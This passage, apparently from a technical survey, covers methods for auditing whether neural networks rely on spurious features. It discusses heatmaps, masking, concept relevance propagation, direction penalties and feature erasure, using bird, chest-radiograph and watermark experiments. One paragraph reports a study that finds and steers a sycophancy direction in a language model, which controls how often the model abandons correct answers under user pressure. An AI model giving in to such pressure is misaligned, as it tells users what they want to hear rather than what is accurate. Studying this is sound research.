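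As a check, Cohen and colleagues added 0.3 times an arched-eyebrow score to a classifier for smiling. For the photograph they show, the ratio between that classifier and the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method can therefore find a planted shortcut, but a low ratio is weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, because the autoencoder may be unable to change the feature (they found that theirs handled birds poorly) and the second classifier may not detect the feature it is named for.

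### When the background is separate

A map is more likely to distinguish features that occupy different pixels, such as a landscape and the bird in front of it. Fel and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for photographs of waterbirds on land, which a classifier that relies on the background tends to get wrong. After ordinary training, the maps for the waterbird score spread over the landscape, but after training with a penalty on reliance on the background, they concentrated on the bird. This is some evidence that the classifier relied less on the background, because the bird's colour and shape can't explain why the earlier maps marked the trees behind it.

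A Grad-CAM map of a late layer that marks only the bird is weaker evidence than it looks that the network ignores the background. By that layer, attention or repeated convolution has mixed information from different places, so a position no longer corresponds to a single patch of the photograph. Suppose attention copies the background coordinate $g$ to the bird's position, which now holds $(b, g)$, and leaves $(0, 0)$ at the background's position. The score is $b + 2g$. For a waterbird on water, a Grad-CAM map of this layer marks only the bird, yet replacing the water with land changes the score by 4.

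The opposite error is also possible. If the same channel had also contained a copy of $g$ at the background's position, Grad-CAM would have marked that position even though the network doesn't use $g$ there, because the method applies one averaged weight to a channel at every position.

This kind of mixing happens in real networks, such as Huang and Chang's shape-counting transformer. Fel and colleagues' bird classifier reads its answer from a summary position that doesn't correspond to any part of the photograph, so all the information it relies on has to move to that position.

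Tracing gradients back to the pixels avoids the mistake in the invented example, but it brings back the problems of flat gradients and arbitrary baselines. A more direct check is to hide part of the image. Fel and colleagues did this with a chainsaw classifier they had trained to rely on the saw rather than the wood being cut. Hiding the saw lowered the chainsaw score by about 63%, while hiding the wood raised it slightly. They also hid control regions of equal area, since any large gray patch may disturb a network.

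Masking can't separate features that share a region. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) automate masking for named concepts. To test whether a classifier that distinguishes men from women relies on smiling, their method finds smiling faces, hides the area around the mouth and records how the prediction changes. But this also hides lipstick, beards and moustaches, which are good clues to whether the person is a man or a woman. Tokas and colleagues report that their scores agree with reference scores better than those of two earlier methods do, but the reference scores also came from hiding regions, so they have the same weakness.

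This weakness matters less for a claim of disuse than for a claim of use. If hiding the mouth changes a classifier's prediction, anything in that area could be the cause, but an unchanged prediction is evidence against reliance on smiling, lipstick and beards all at once. There are two exceptions, both seen in the invented networks. The effects of features within the region may cancel out, or a copy of a feature elsewhere in the image may be enough to keep the prediction the same.

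### Maps that follow the image

In the examples so far, the maps have marked the right place in the input without showing which property there the network uses. Maps can also mark a place the network doesn't rely on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if every signal moved less than 10%.

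They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that marks only the signal, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For plain gradients on hand radiographs with the tag, reliant networks scored 0.65 and normal ones 0.56. On the dog photographs, reliant networks scored 0.71 and normal ones 0.76, so the maps of networks that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in a map could therefore tell almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

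A network's dependence on background blur was even harder to detect. Blur is a property of the same pixels as the background, and none of the four attribution methods revealed the dependence reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. People who did not know about the possible shortcuts gave classifiers that relied on them a median rating of 3 with heatmaps and 4 with no explanation, so the heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. Warning people about the shortcuts did not lower the median for heatmaps. The median fell to 2 only for people given scores from TCAV, a method that measures how the output responds to movement along a direction learned from examples of a named concept. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it too failed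 on blur, and someone has to think of a concept before testing it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated what the maps were responding to. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, and in the third, it appeared on none.

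The training setting clearly affected the networks' behaviour. On balanced test images, networks trained in the confounded setting ranked a random dog above a random cat 79% of the time, compared with 89% for those trained in the balanced setting. If maps reflect what a network has learned, the confounded networks' maps should have assigned much more importance to the watermark.

The watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance in both the confounded and the balanced setting. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while the setting the network came from explained 2% to 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't involve the network.

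The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. This isn't entirely an error, since watermarks did disturb these networks somewhat, lowering their ranking score from 90% on clean images to 85% on confounded ones. The comparison between confounded and balanced training is therefore more informative, and it is also the closest to an audit of disuse. An auditor who retrained a confounded network on balanced data and then looked at a few heatmaps would probably see the watermark highlighted as strongly as before.

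Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and a third did so in two of the three settings. These methods probably compare each pixel with a baseline of zero, which had changed from black to white.

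Researchers also studied lightness, which is a property of every pixel and so has no location of its own. They darkened half the animal photographs and brightened half the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images ranked balanced test images correctly only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for images like those in training. For four of the five methods, the importance of lightness depended mainly on the brightness of the test image, regardless of how the network was trained.

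Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with the methods' default parameters, and they discarded the sign of each pixel's score, even though the sign might have helped distinguish the settings. Training also had a small but statistically reliable effect, which could be detected by averaging over thousands of maps but not by glancing at one.

### Suppressor variables

A network may have a good reason to read a watermark that says nothing about the label. A **suppressor variable** is an input that is statistically independent of the label but helps a network to remove unwanted variation from another input. Let $a$ be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let $m$ be 1 if there is a watermark and 0 if not, independently of the animal. One pixel shows the animal through the watermark, and another shows the watermark against plain sky:

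$$x_1 = a + m, \qquad x_2 = m, \qquad s = x_1 - x_2 = a.$$

The second pixel is a suppressor. It carries no information about the animal, but subtracting it from $x_1$ recovers $a$ exactly. Its gradient is −1, which has the same magnitude as the gradient of $x_1$, so a heatmap that ignores signs will mark both pixels equally.

Whether the network uses the watermark depends on whether "the watermark" means the pixel $x_2$ or the feature. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the score, so the network relies on that pixel. But adding a real watermark raises both pixels by 1 and leaves the score at $a$, so the output doesn't depend on the feature. The network called Cancelling has the same arrangement, except that here the classifier works because of the cancellation.

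An auditor who misread the map and forced the network to ignore $x_2$ would make it depend on the watermark, because its score would become $x_1 = a + m$. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the networks with balanced training scored about 89% on all three kinds of test image, so they had no dependence on the watermark to correct, however bright it looked on the maps.

### Attribution to concepts

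One reply to all this is that attribution doesn't have to stop at pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe an ordinary heatmap as many overlapping decision processes added together, and propose separating them again. Their starting point is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which passes the score back through the network. If input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to a neuron's total $z_j$, it receives the same share of that neuron's relevance $R_j$:

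$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

Concept relevance propagation separates features that occupy the same place in the input by filtering relevance by channel. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of the others to zero, and propagates what remains back to the pixels. If an object's shape contributes 1 to a score and its colour contributes 2, the ordinary map gives the object 3, while the filtered maps give it 1 for shape and 2 for colour. To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which that channel was most relevant to a prediction.

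For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map marked the head most strongly. The filtered maps separated two channels on the head, one for red spots and one for black eyes, and showed that the dotted texture of the body contributed more than either. In another case, several channels were active on the same buttons of a remote control. Those for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", and one for keyboard keys counted against it. A single map would have hidden this conflict by adding the contributions together.

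The same method exposed a watermark that a network used to recognise safes. Silencing the 20 channels most relevant in the watermark's area lowered the network's confidence but was not decisive for its answer. One of the channels also responded to watermarks in photographs of whistles and mops, and to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. It seems to detect thin white strokes in general, so deleting it would also damage its legitimate uses. A channel is therefore not the same thing as a feature. If the watermark and the whiskers were in the same photograph, filtering by channel would not separate them.

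In a user study, people judged whether a black border around the image had influenced a classifier's prediction. With concept relevance propagation, they correctly identified 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it had not. With Grad-CAM the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, and with Integrated Gradients both were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The cases without influence are the important ones for disuse, and even with the best method people wrongly saw an influence in more than a quarter of them. The border also occupied its own part of the image, so the study doesn't test how well people can separate overlapping features. And since Achtibat and colleagues built concept relevance propagation on LRP, it may share LRP's tendency to follow bright pixels, which Clark and colleagues measured only for whole maps.

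### The chest-drain experiment

Another approach is to work with a direction in the activations instead of a region of the image. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the drain used to treat it can cover the same part of a radiograph but move the activation in different directions. Fel and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, a large collection of chest radiographs, with a pneumothorax classifier. Such a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

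In the training set, the drain was a perfect shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Half of the 1,152 radiographs, each from a different patient, showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. An existing radiograph network with fixed weights turned each image into 768 numbers averaged over all positions, and a linear classifier was trained on these numbers. Because of the averaging, the classifier receives a mixture of what is in the image, not a map of it. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain.

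With ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%. The same classifier reached 56.0% when trained on data in which drains and disease were unrelated.

To find the drain direction $v$, Fel and colleagues took 600 other radiographs, 150 from each combination, and subtracted the average activation without a drain from the average with one. They then retrained on the confounded images with a penalty on the squared attribution along $v$. In its simplest form the attribution is the gradient of the score in that direction. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, this is

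$$\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle = \langle w, v\rangle,$$

so a strong penalty pushes the weights to be perpendicular to the drain direction. All the forms of the penalty that they tried closed most of the gap between 33.3% and 56.0%, and so did methods that erase the direction from the activations.

Fel and colleagues also tried to do without drain labels. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 12,288 features, and had a language model look at example images for the 120 that best predicted the disease label. In one version of the instructions they mentioned drains, and in the other they asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of pneumothorax. They used the features the model marked as suspicious to sort the 600 radiographs, then derived up to eight directions from the sorted images. Penalising these directions matched the 56.0% of balanced training and in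 several cases exceeded it.

Eight directions worked better than one, even when the labels came from drain annotations. Drains vary in side, course and position, and the more general instructions also turned up electrode leads, printed text and image borders. A single average direction for "drain" therefore seems to miss part of what the classifier relied on, so an auditor who tested only that direction could conclude too early that the classifier doesn't use the drain.

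With 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the accuracy by four percentage points, so small advantages over balanced training may be chance. Even the repaired classifiers were not much good at recognising the disease in their worst group, given that a coin flip would average 50% in every group. The experiment shows that a penalty on a direction can undo most of the harm from a shortcut that a heatmap could not easily separate from the lung, but it doesn't show that the repaired classifiers ignore drains. Testing that would require comparing their scores for the same chest with and without a drain.

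### When two features share a direction too

The remedy depends on the two features having different directions. Suppose the activation is

$$z = c\,u + d\,v, \qquad u = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad v = (1,\ 0),$$

where $c$ is the strength of the disease and $d$ that of the drain. The directions overlap, since $\langle u,v\rangle = 0.8$. A classifier whose weights have length one and are perpendicular to $v$ has $w = (0,1)$. Its score is $0.6c$, so it ignores the drain but has lost 40% of its sensitivity to the disease.

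Choosing which direction to penalise is harder when features overlap. The best linear reader of the drain must not respond to the disease, so it measures along $(1, -\tfrac43)$, which is perpendicular to $u$. A penalty along this direction would leave $w = u$, with the score $c + 0.8d$. The classifier would still depend heavily on the drain, even though the auditor had penalised the direction that detects drains perfectly. Fel and colleagues distinguish the direction in which a feature is easiest to detect from the direction in which it moves the activation, and the penalty should be applied along the second.

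As the overlap grows, even the right direction works less well. If $u = v$, the activation is $(c + d)\,v$, which contains only the sum of the two features. No probe, patch or penalty at that layer can then treat them separately, because the same sum could come from a sick patient without a drain or a healthy one with a drain. An auditor can look for an earlier layer where the features are still separate, or change one feature in the input and see whether the score changes. But if the network has merged the features by the time it computes its score, adjusting the later layers cannot make it rely on one and not the other. That requires retraining the earlier layers to keep the two separate.

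Finding out whether the directions differ also requires examples in which one feature appears without the other. If every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain, the average difference between the groups contains both features, and the data provide no way to separate them. The language model in the CheXpert experiment needed no drain labels, but the 600 radiographs it helped to sort included drains without disease and disease without drains. For a shortcut that nobody has thought of, such images may not be available.

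### Many features in one word

In text, a single word usually carries several features. The word "actress" on a résumé indicates the applicant's occupation and sex, and it is also a singular noun. If a heatmap highlights "actress", the screening model might value acting experience, or it might favour or penalise women. Replacing the word with "actor" changes mainly the sex, and replacing it with "waitress" changes mainly the occupation, so these replacements can distinguish the two explanations when the heatmap can't. In activation patching, the choice of donor input likewise determines which features change.

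Language models mix information between positions at least as much as image models do. A language model predicts the next word from the activation at the last position, which must by then hold whatever the model relies on from the whole text. Knowing that this position matters therefore tells us very little about which features the model uses. It is more useful to find which direction in the activation matters, as in Yao and colleagues' verb-agreement circuit.

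Fel and colleagues looked for a sycophancy direction in the language model OLMo 3 7B, one that distinguishes replies that give in to a user's objection from replies that stand firm. By pushing the activations along it, they could move the share of answers the model changed under pressure anywhere from 0% to 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%. Yet when they highlighted the words in the training replies that activated the direction most, the pattern looked much like that for random directions, with many sentence boundaries and formatting marks, so an auditor reading the highlighted text would have had no hint of what the direction does.

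They also checked whether a similar sycophancy direction overlapped with the average difference between preferred and rejected replies, which represents what the model was supposed to learn. During training with a penalty on sycophancy, the cosine between the two stayed below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction, so by this measure they barely overlapped. Individual skills could still overlap more with sycophancy, because the measure covers only the average difference.

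Text has an advantage over images because, in many language models, a word can affect the activations at later positions but not at earlier ones. Fel and colleagues used this to test whether a probe could still detect capitulation. They averaged the activations over the words of a reply before its final answer letter, so the probe could respond to an apology such as "I stand corrected" but not to the letter that followed. If they had included the letter's position, the apology and the answer would have been in the same place again.

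## Training a network not to rely on a feature

An engineer who finds that an image classifier relies on the background can try to train it not to. Accuracy on photographs with mismatched backgrounds may show that the training helped, but it doesn't show how the network changed. Later layers may have stopped using information about the background, or earlier layers may have stopped encoding it. The network may also encode that information in a form that the engineer's probe no longer detects, in which case it could still rely on the background.

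### Retraining only the last layer

The simplest remedy is to retrain only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues train a classifier in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set of photographs in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.

In the invented network with $s = b + 2g$, $b$ stands for the bird and $g$ for the background. The background doesn't help predict the label in the balanced set, so the new last layer gives it no weight. The network then resembles the one with $s = b$, which still encodes the background but doesn't use it.

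Real bird classifiers are similar enough for this to work. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for a composite photograph are roughly the sum of the scores for the background alone and the bird alone. On the standard bird dataset, their method raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background predicts the label in those data.

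Methods that retrain the whole network may work in much the same way. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO, gives extra weight during training to whichever group the network handles worst. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) fitted new last layers to networks trained with and without group DRO, and the two sets of networks then performed about equally well. Most of group DRO's benefit had therefore come from how the last layer weighted the features, and little from a better representation of the bird. *Complexity Matters* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the background to stay encoded. In the networks it analyses, a spurious feature, once learned, persists even after the network learns the feature that matters.

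A retrained last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers have kept separate. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that networks remain susceptible to spurious features after this retraining. Their later study, *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. A network recognised 37% of malignant lesions when a patch was present. Refitting its last layer on balanced data raised this to 51%, or to 56% when the neurons whose heatmaps fell mainly on the patch were disconnected first. Other neurons' heatmaps moved between patch and lesion from image to image, which suggests that those neurons mix the two features.

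Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with texture. They retrained the last layer of an image classifier on pictures with the original textures removed. When shape and texture suggested different answers, the retrained classifier followed shape 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4%. A network trained from scratch on such pictures did so 81.4% of the time.

The method also depends on the data used to refit the last layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why refitting sometimes helps even when nobody has balanced the groups. They concluded that the refitting data were usually better balanced than the training data. When the two were equally balanced, refitting gave no improvement.

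### When every background matches the bird

The data cannot be balanced if no photograph shows a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A network that Le and colleagues trained on such data recognised only 22% of waterbirds on land. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) does not test last-layer retraining in this case because earlier work had established that the method fails there. The paper's method, which first trains the representation to be insensitive to backgrounds, kept accuracy in the worst group above 90%.

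Fel and colleagues studied the same case with 2,066 training birds, all on matching backgrounds. The bird and the background then predict the labels equally well. In the invented network, $b$ and $g$ are equal on every training photograph, so $b + 2g$ and $3b$ give the same scores and have the same loss. But on mismatched photographs, $b + 2g$ is always wrong and $3b$ is always right.

To break the tie, Fel and colleagues added the same kind of penalty as they used for chest drains. They split the network at a chosen layer into an encoder, which turns the photograph into an activation $z$, and a readout, which turns $z$ into the score $s$. The background direction $v$ is the one they found by subtraction from 64 paired birds. Finding it requires no bird labels, but the paired photographs do supply information that the training set lacks. Training then minimises

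$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}(\nu^2),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the usual loss on the labels, $\nu$ is the attribution of the score to the background direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two of the attributions they tried are

$$\nu_{\text{gradient}} = \langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle, \qquad \nu_{\text{gradient} \times \text{input}} = \langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle\,\langle z, v\rangle.$$

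Others measure how the score responds when the background coordinate is deleted, disturbed with noise or swapped with another photograph's.

If the activations are fixed and the readout is linear with weights $w$, the choice of attribution hardly matters. Fel and colleagues prove that each penalty then equals $c\,\langle w, v\rangle^2$ for some positive constant $c$, and adjusting $\lambda$ compensates for differences in $c$. In the invented network, all weights $(w_b, w_g)$ that add up to 3 have the same loss on the labels, and among them $(3, 0)$ minimizes the penalty $\lambda c\,w_g^2$.

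The experiments supported this. With the image model DINOv2 as a fixed encoder, every penalty brought accuracy in the worst group above 95% with a linear readout and above 94% with a three-layer one. When Fel and colleagues trained the whole network and applied the penalty at the last layer, accuracy in the worst group was between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% without a penalty. These are averages over three runs.

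The 256 test birds each appear on both backgrounds, which gives 128 photographs in each of the four groups. Accuracy in the worst group was 97.7%, or about three errors, so the four groups together had at most about twelve. Swapping the background can change a bird's predicted label only if one of its two photographs is misclassified, so it changed the label for at most about 5% of the birds. This is strong evidence that the predicted labels had nearly stopped depending on the background, although the network's scores may still have changed.

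### Choosing the direction to penalise

The choice of direction mattered much more than the choice of attribution. With a fixed encoder and the gradient-times-input penalty, accuracy in the worst group was about 90% when the penalised direction was the difference between the average activations on water and on land. It was about 80% when the direction came from a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced photographs.

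A probe's direction can mislead when two features overlap, as in the example of the drain and the disease. It can also mislead when they don't, because a probe favours coordinates with little unrelated variation. Suppose that changing land to water moves the activation by $(1,\ 0.5)$. Among photographs with the same background, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The best linear probe divides each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives

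$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4},\ \tfrac{0.5}{0.25}\right) = (0.25,\ 2),$$

a direction that lies almost entirely along the quiet second coordinate. A readout with weights $(8, -1)$ is perpendicular to this direction, so it pays no penalty. Yet changing the background still moves its score by $8 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 7.5$. If the penalty had used the difference of averages, a readout would have avoided it only by having weights proportional to $(1, -2)$, and the background would not have moved the score at all.

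Fel and colleagues also tried the directions in between, by maximising

$$J_\gamma(v) = R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma.$$

Here $R^2(v)$ measures how well position along $v$ predicts the background, and $V(v)$ is the variance of the activations along $v$. At $\gamma = 0$ only prediction counts, and the result is the least-squares probe. At $\gamma = 1$ the result is the difference of averages, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the direction of greatest variance, whatever the cause of that variance. Worst-group accuracy was lowest at $\gamma = 0$, at about 61% for a linear readout and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly, was about level between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, and then declined as the penalty began to restrict variation unrelated to the background. The difference of averages was therefore one of a range of good choices, and finding it requires no search.

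### Four outcomes behind similar accuracy

When the encoder can change too, a high accuracy in the worst group leaves open what became of the background. To find out, Fel and colleagues tested whether the original direction $v_0$ could still detect it, and then trained new linear and nonlinear probes on the same layer. Together with a test of the output, these probes can distinguish four outcomes:

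| What happened to the background | Original direction | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe | Can the output still rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The readout stopped reading it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | No |
| The encoder stopped encoding it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Usually not |
| The encoder moved it to another direction | Weakens or fails | Detects it | Detects it | Yes |
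| It remains only in a nonlinear form | Fails | Fails | Detects it | Yes, through nonlinear later layers |

("Usually not" allows for scores such as $s = bg$, which depend on the background although no probe can recover it from the activation.)

A network that relies heavily on the background gives the same three probe results as one whose readout no longer uses it, so only a test of the output can distinguish them. If the probe along the original direction fails, the encoder may have erased the background, moved it to another direction, or encoded it in a form that linear probes can't detect, and only erasure is good evidence that the network has stopped using it.

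### Why one penalty leaves the background encoded and another erases it

When the whole network was trained and the penalty was applied at the last layer, the gradient penalty left the background almost perfectly readable along the original direction. With the most accurate penalties, reading the background along that direction was close to chance, and a new nonlinear probe also failed to recover it. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference.

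The explanation lies in which parts of the network can reduce each penalty. Let $r = \langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$ be how strongly the readout responds to the background, and $a = \langle z, v\rangle$ how strongly the activation encodes it. The two penalties, and their derivatives with respect to $a$, are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:} &\quad r^2, & \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,r^2 &= 0,\\
\text{gradient} \times \text{input:} &\quad r^2a^2, & \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,r^2a^2 &= 2r^2a.
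\end{aligned}$$

This assumes that $r$ does not depend on the activation, which is true for a linear readout. The gradient penalty then has zero derivative with respect to $a$, so it does not train the encoder. At $r = 2$ and $a = 1$, the gradient-times-input penalty has a derivative of 8 with respect to $a$ and 4 with respect to $r$. A training step of size 0.05 on this penalty alone would lower $a$ from 1 to 0.6 and $r$ from 2 to 1.8. The penalty is zero when either $a$ or $r$ is zero, so the network can satisfy it by no longer encoding the background, even if the readout would still respond to the background if it were encoded.

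The same reasoning nearly holds for a readout built from ReLU units. Its gradient depends on the activation only through which units are on, and a small change in the activation usually doesn't change which ones are. Fel and colleagues' readout used a smoother relative of ReLU, so their gradient penalty could put some pressure on the encoder, but the background stayed readable. The averages for the four groups of photographs moved during training but did not merge. When the penalty used gradient times input and the direction was regularly updated, the averages for water and land backgrounds merged within each type of bird.

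In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Fel and colleagues multiplied the part of the training signal that passes through $a$ by a factor between 0 and 1. When the factor was 0, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above a critical value, the original direction abruptly stopped detecting the background. Stronger penalties lowered this critical value. An engineer can therefore use the gradient-times-input penalty without encouraging erasure by blocking the signal through $a$.

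Erasure can also be incomplete, and how much is erased depends on the network. In runs that tracked the effect of the gradient-times-input penalty over time, the original direction's score fell almost to chance in DINOv2, but the score of new probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. In ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the background remained linearly readable throughout. So "the encoder stopped encoding the background" may describe a partial loss, which looks larger than it is when measured by the original direction alone.

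### How a new encoding grows

If the penalty applies to a fixed direction, the encoder can still represent the background along another one. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalty on $v_0$, the difference between the average activations on water and on land rotated away from $v_0$ as training continued, whereas its direction barely changed without a penalty.

They explain this with a two-layer linear network and a stricter intervention, which deletes the original direction outright:

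$$z = Wx, \qquad \hat{y} = w^\top P z.$$

The input $x$ lists the features, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which one feature moves the activation, and $W_g$ is the column for the background. The fixed projection $P$ removes the direction that encoded the background when the intervention began. The vector $w$ holds the readout's weights, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and $\delta = \hat{y} - y$ is its error. Training continues with the projection in place and lowers the average of $\tfrac12\delta^2$.

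1. If the column $W_g$ changes by a small vector $u$, the prediction changes by $\langle Pw, u\rangle\,x_g$, where $x_g$ is the value of the background feature. The vector $Pw$ is the part of the readout's weights that survives the projection.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W_g$ is therefore $(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}(\delta x_g)$. Gradient descent moves the column the opposite way, at the rate
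$$\dot{W}_g = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}(\delta x_g).$$
3. Before the projection, the trained network's errors are uncorrelated with the background, so $\mathbb{E}(\delta x_g) = 0$ and the column doesn't move.
4. Let $\beta > 0$ be the weight of the background in the best linear prediction. Deleting the background takes $\beta x_g$ out of the prediction. If the background is independent of the other features, then $\mathbb{E}(\delta x_g) = -\beta$.
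5. The column therefore starts to change at the rate $\dot{W}_g = \beta\,Pw$, whose length is $\lVert Pw\rVert\beta$.

For example, suppose the target is $y = 3b + 2g$, with $b$ and $g$ independent and each equally often +1 and −1. Let the bird's column be $(1, 0)$, the background's column $(0, 1)$ and the readout's weights $w = (3, 2)$, which fits the target perfectly. Deleting the second coordinate gives $Pw = (3, 0)$ and the prediction $3b$. The error is $-2g$, so $\mathbb{E}(\delta g) = -2$ and

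$$\dot{W}_g = -(3, 0) \times (-2) = (6, 0).$$

The length of this vector is $\lVert Pw\rVert\beta = 3 \times 2 = 6$. A training step of size $\eta = 0.01$ changes the background's column from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.06, 1)$. The projection still deletes the second coordinate, but the readout now receives $b + 0.06g$ in the first, and the prediction becomes

$$3(b + 0.06g) = 3b + 0.18g.$$

The background's weight in the prediction has grown from 0 to $\eta\lVert Pw\rVert^2\beta = 0.01 \times 9 \times 2 = 0.18$. One factor of $\lVert Pw\rVert$ comes from how fast the new encoding grows, and the other from how strongly the readout responds to it.

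The new encoding starts growing immediately, because its growth rate doesn't depend on how much of it already exists. The background's old coordinate stays at 1, because the projection blocks any training signal to it. An auditor who probed the activation before the projection would find the old encoding unchanged, although the readout can no longer receive it and is starting to rely on the new one.

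The new encoding also shares the direction that the readout uses for the bird. In the example, the background and the bird reach the readout in one coordinate, so deleting it would remove both. Fel and colleagues found a milder overlap when they refitted the LEACE eraser at every step of training on the bird photographs. The cosine between the background and bird directions rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50 and from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2.

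The derivation assumes that the background is independent of the bird, which is the opposite of the bird experiment. If the two are correlated, the bird's weight can grow to replace part of what the projection removed. Suppose the weights of the bird and the background grow equally fast for the same training signal. In a network that starts as $b + 2g$, the projection leaves $b$. If bird and background always match in training, both weights then grow by 1, and training stops at

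$$s = 2b + g,$$

which fits the training data as well as $b + 2g$ did. It gets every mismatched photograph right, although changing the background still changes the score by 2. This may help to explain why accuracy in the worst group rose in Fel and colleagues' experiment even while the encoder was moving the background to a new direction.

When the correlation is high but imperfect, reliance returns in two phases. Fel and colleagues calculate that at a correlation of 0.95, the network has removed about 98% of the extra loss caused by the projection when the background has regained only 53% of its former weight. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the background regains all of its former weight. The claim that the network has stopped relying on the background could therefore be partly true at one stage of training and false later, and an auditor would see almost no change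 in the loss.

One remedy is to recalculate the background direction during training and move the penalty to it. The updates must be frequent enough, because after each one the encoder can start encoding the background along another direction. Fel and colleagues tested different intervals with the gradient-times-input penalty. With an update every 50 steps, accuracy in the worst group rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an update every 5,000 steps, attribution to the background grew back between updates.

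### When only linear readers lose the background

Tracking the feature's direction doesn't always show whether the network has stopped using the feature, either. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at an intermediate layer of DINOv2 while training the whole network. At that layer, the original direction scored 0.44 at detecting the background and a new linear probe scored 0.59, both near chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

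LEACE had equalised the average activations for the two backgrounds, but not how the activations varied around those averages. The later layers converted that remaining difference back into a form that a linear probe could detect. An auditor who ran linear probes only on the layer where LEACE was applied would wrongly conclude that the information about the background had been removed.

The recovery shows that the background was available to later layers, but not that the output relied on it. Fel and colleagues tested reliance more directly in a small artificial network. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. They kept training the network while recalculating a linear erasure every few steps.

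Recalculating the erasure at least every 10 steps left linear probes able to explain at most 1.4% of the feature's variation. Yet immediately after a fresh erasure, the network's accuracy was still 80%. No network can exceed 65.2% on this task without the feature, so it must have been relying on a nonlinear form of the feature that the erasure did not remove. With erasures 20 or more steps apart, the network instead rebuilt a linear encoding. A fresh erasure then lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 65.2% possible without the feature, because it also removed part of what the network needed for the task. These figures come from one run. In five separate runs on a slightly different version of the task, recalculating every 20 steps also produced the nonlinear form, after several hundred steps.

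A network can use a nonlinearly encoded feature only if a later layer can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer above the erasure, so that a linear readout followed directly, accuracy fell to about 50%. A nonlinear probe could still recover much of the feature, but the readout could not use it. A nonlinear probe can therefore succeed whether or not the network relies on the feature, which depends on the layers that follow.

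Comparing the network's accuracy with the best accuracy possible without the feature is a useful test only if the feature helps predict the labels in the test data. In a balanced set of bird photographs, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, so it is still better to compare the network's scores for the same bird on water and on land.

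## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who says that a network has stopped using a feature is comparing two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network's weights from different stages of training. The later checkpoint has often been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on narrower data. The comparison is fair only if the auditor tests the same feature in both checkpoints, using the same inputs and the same size of intervention.

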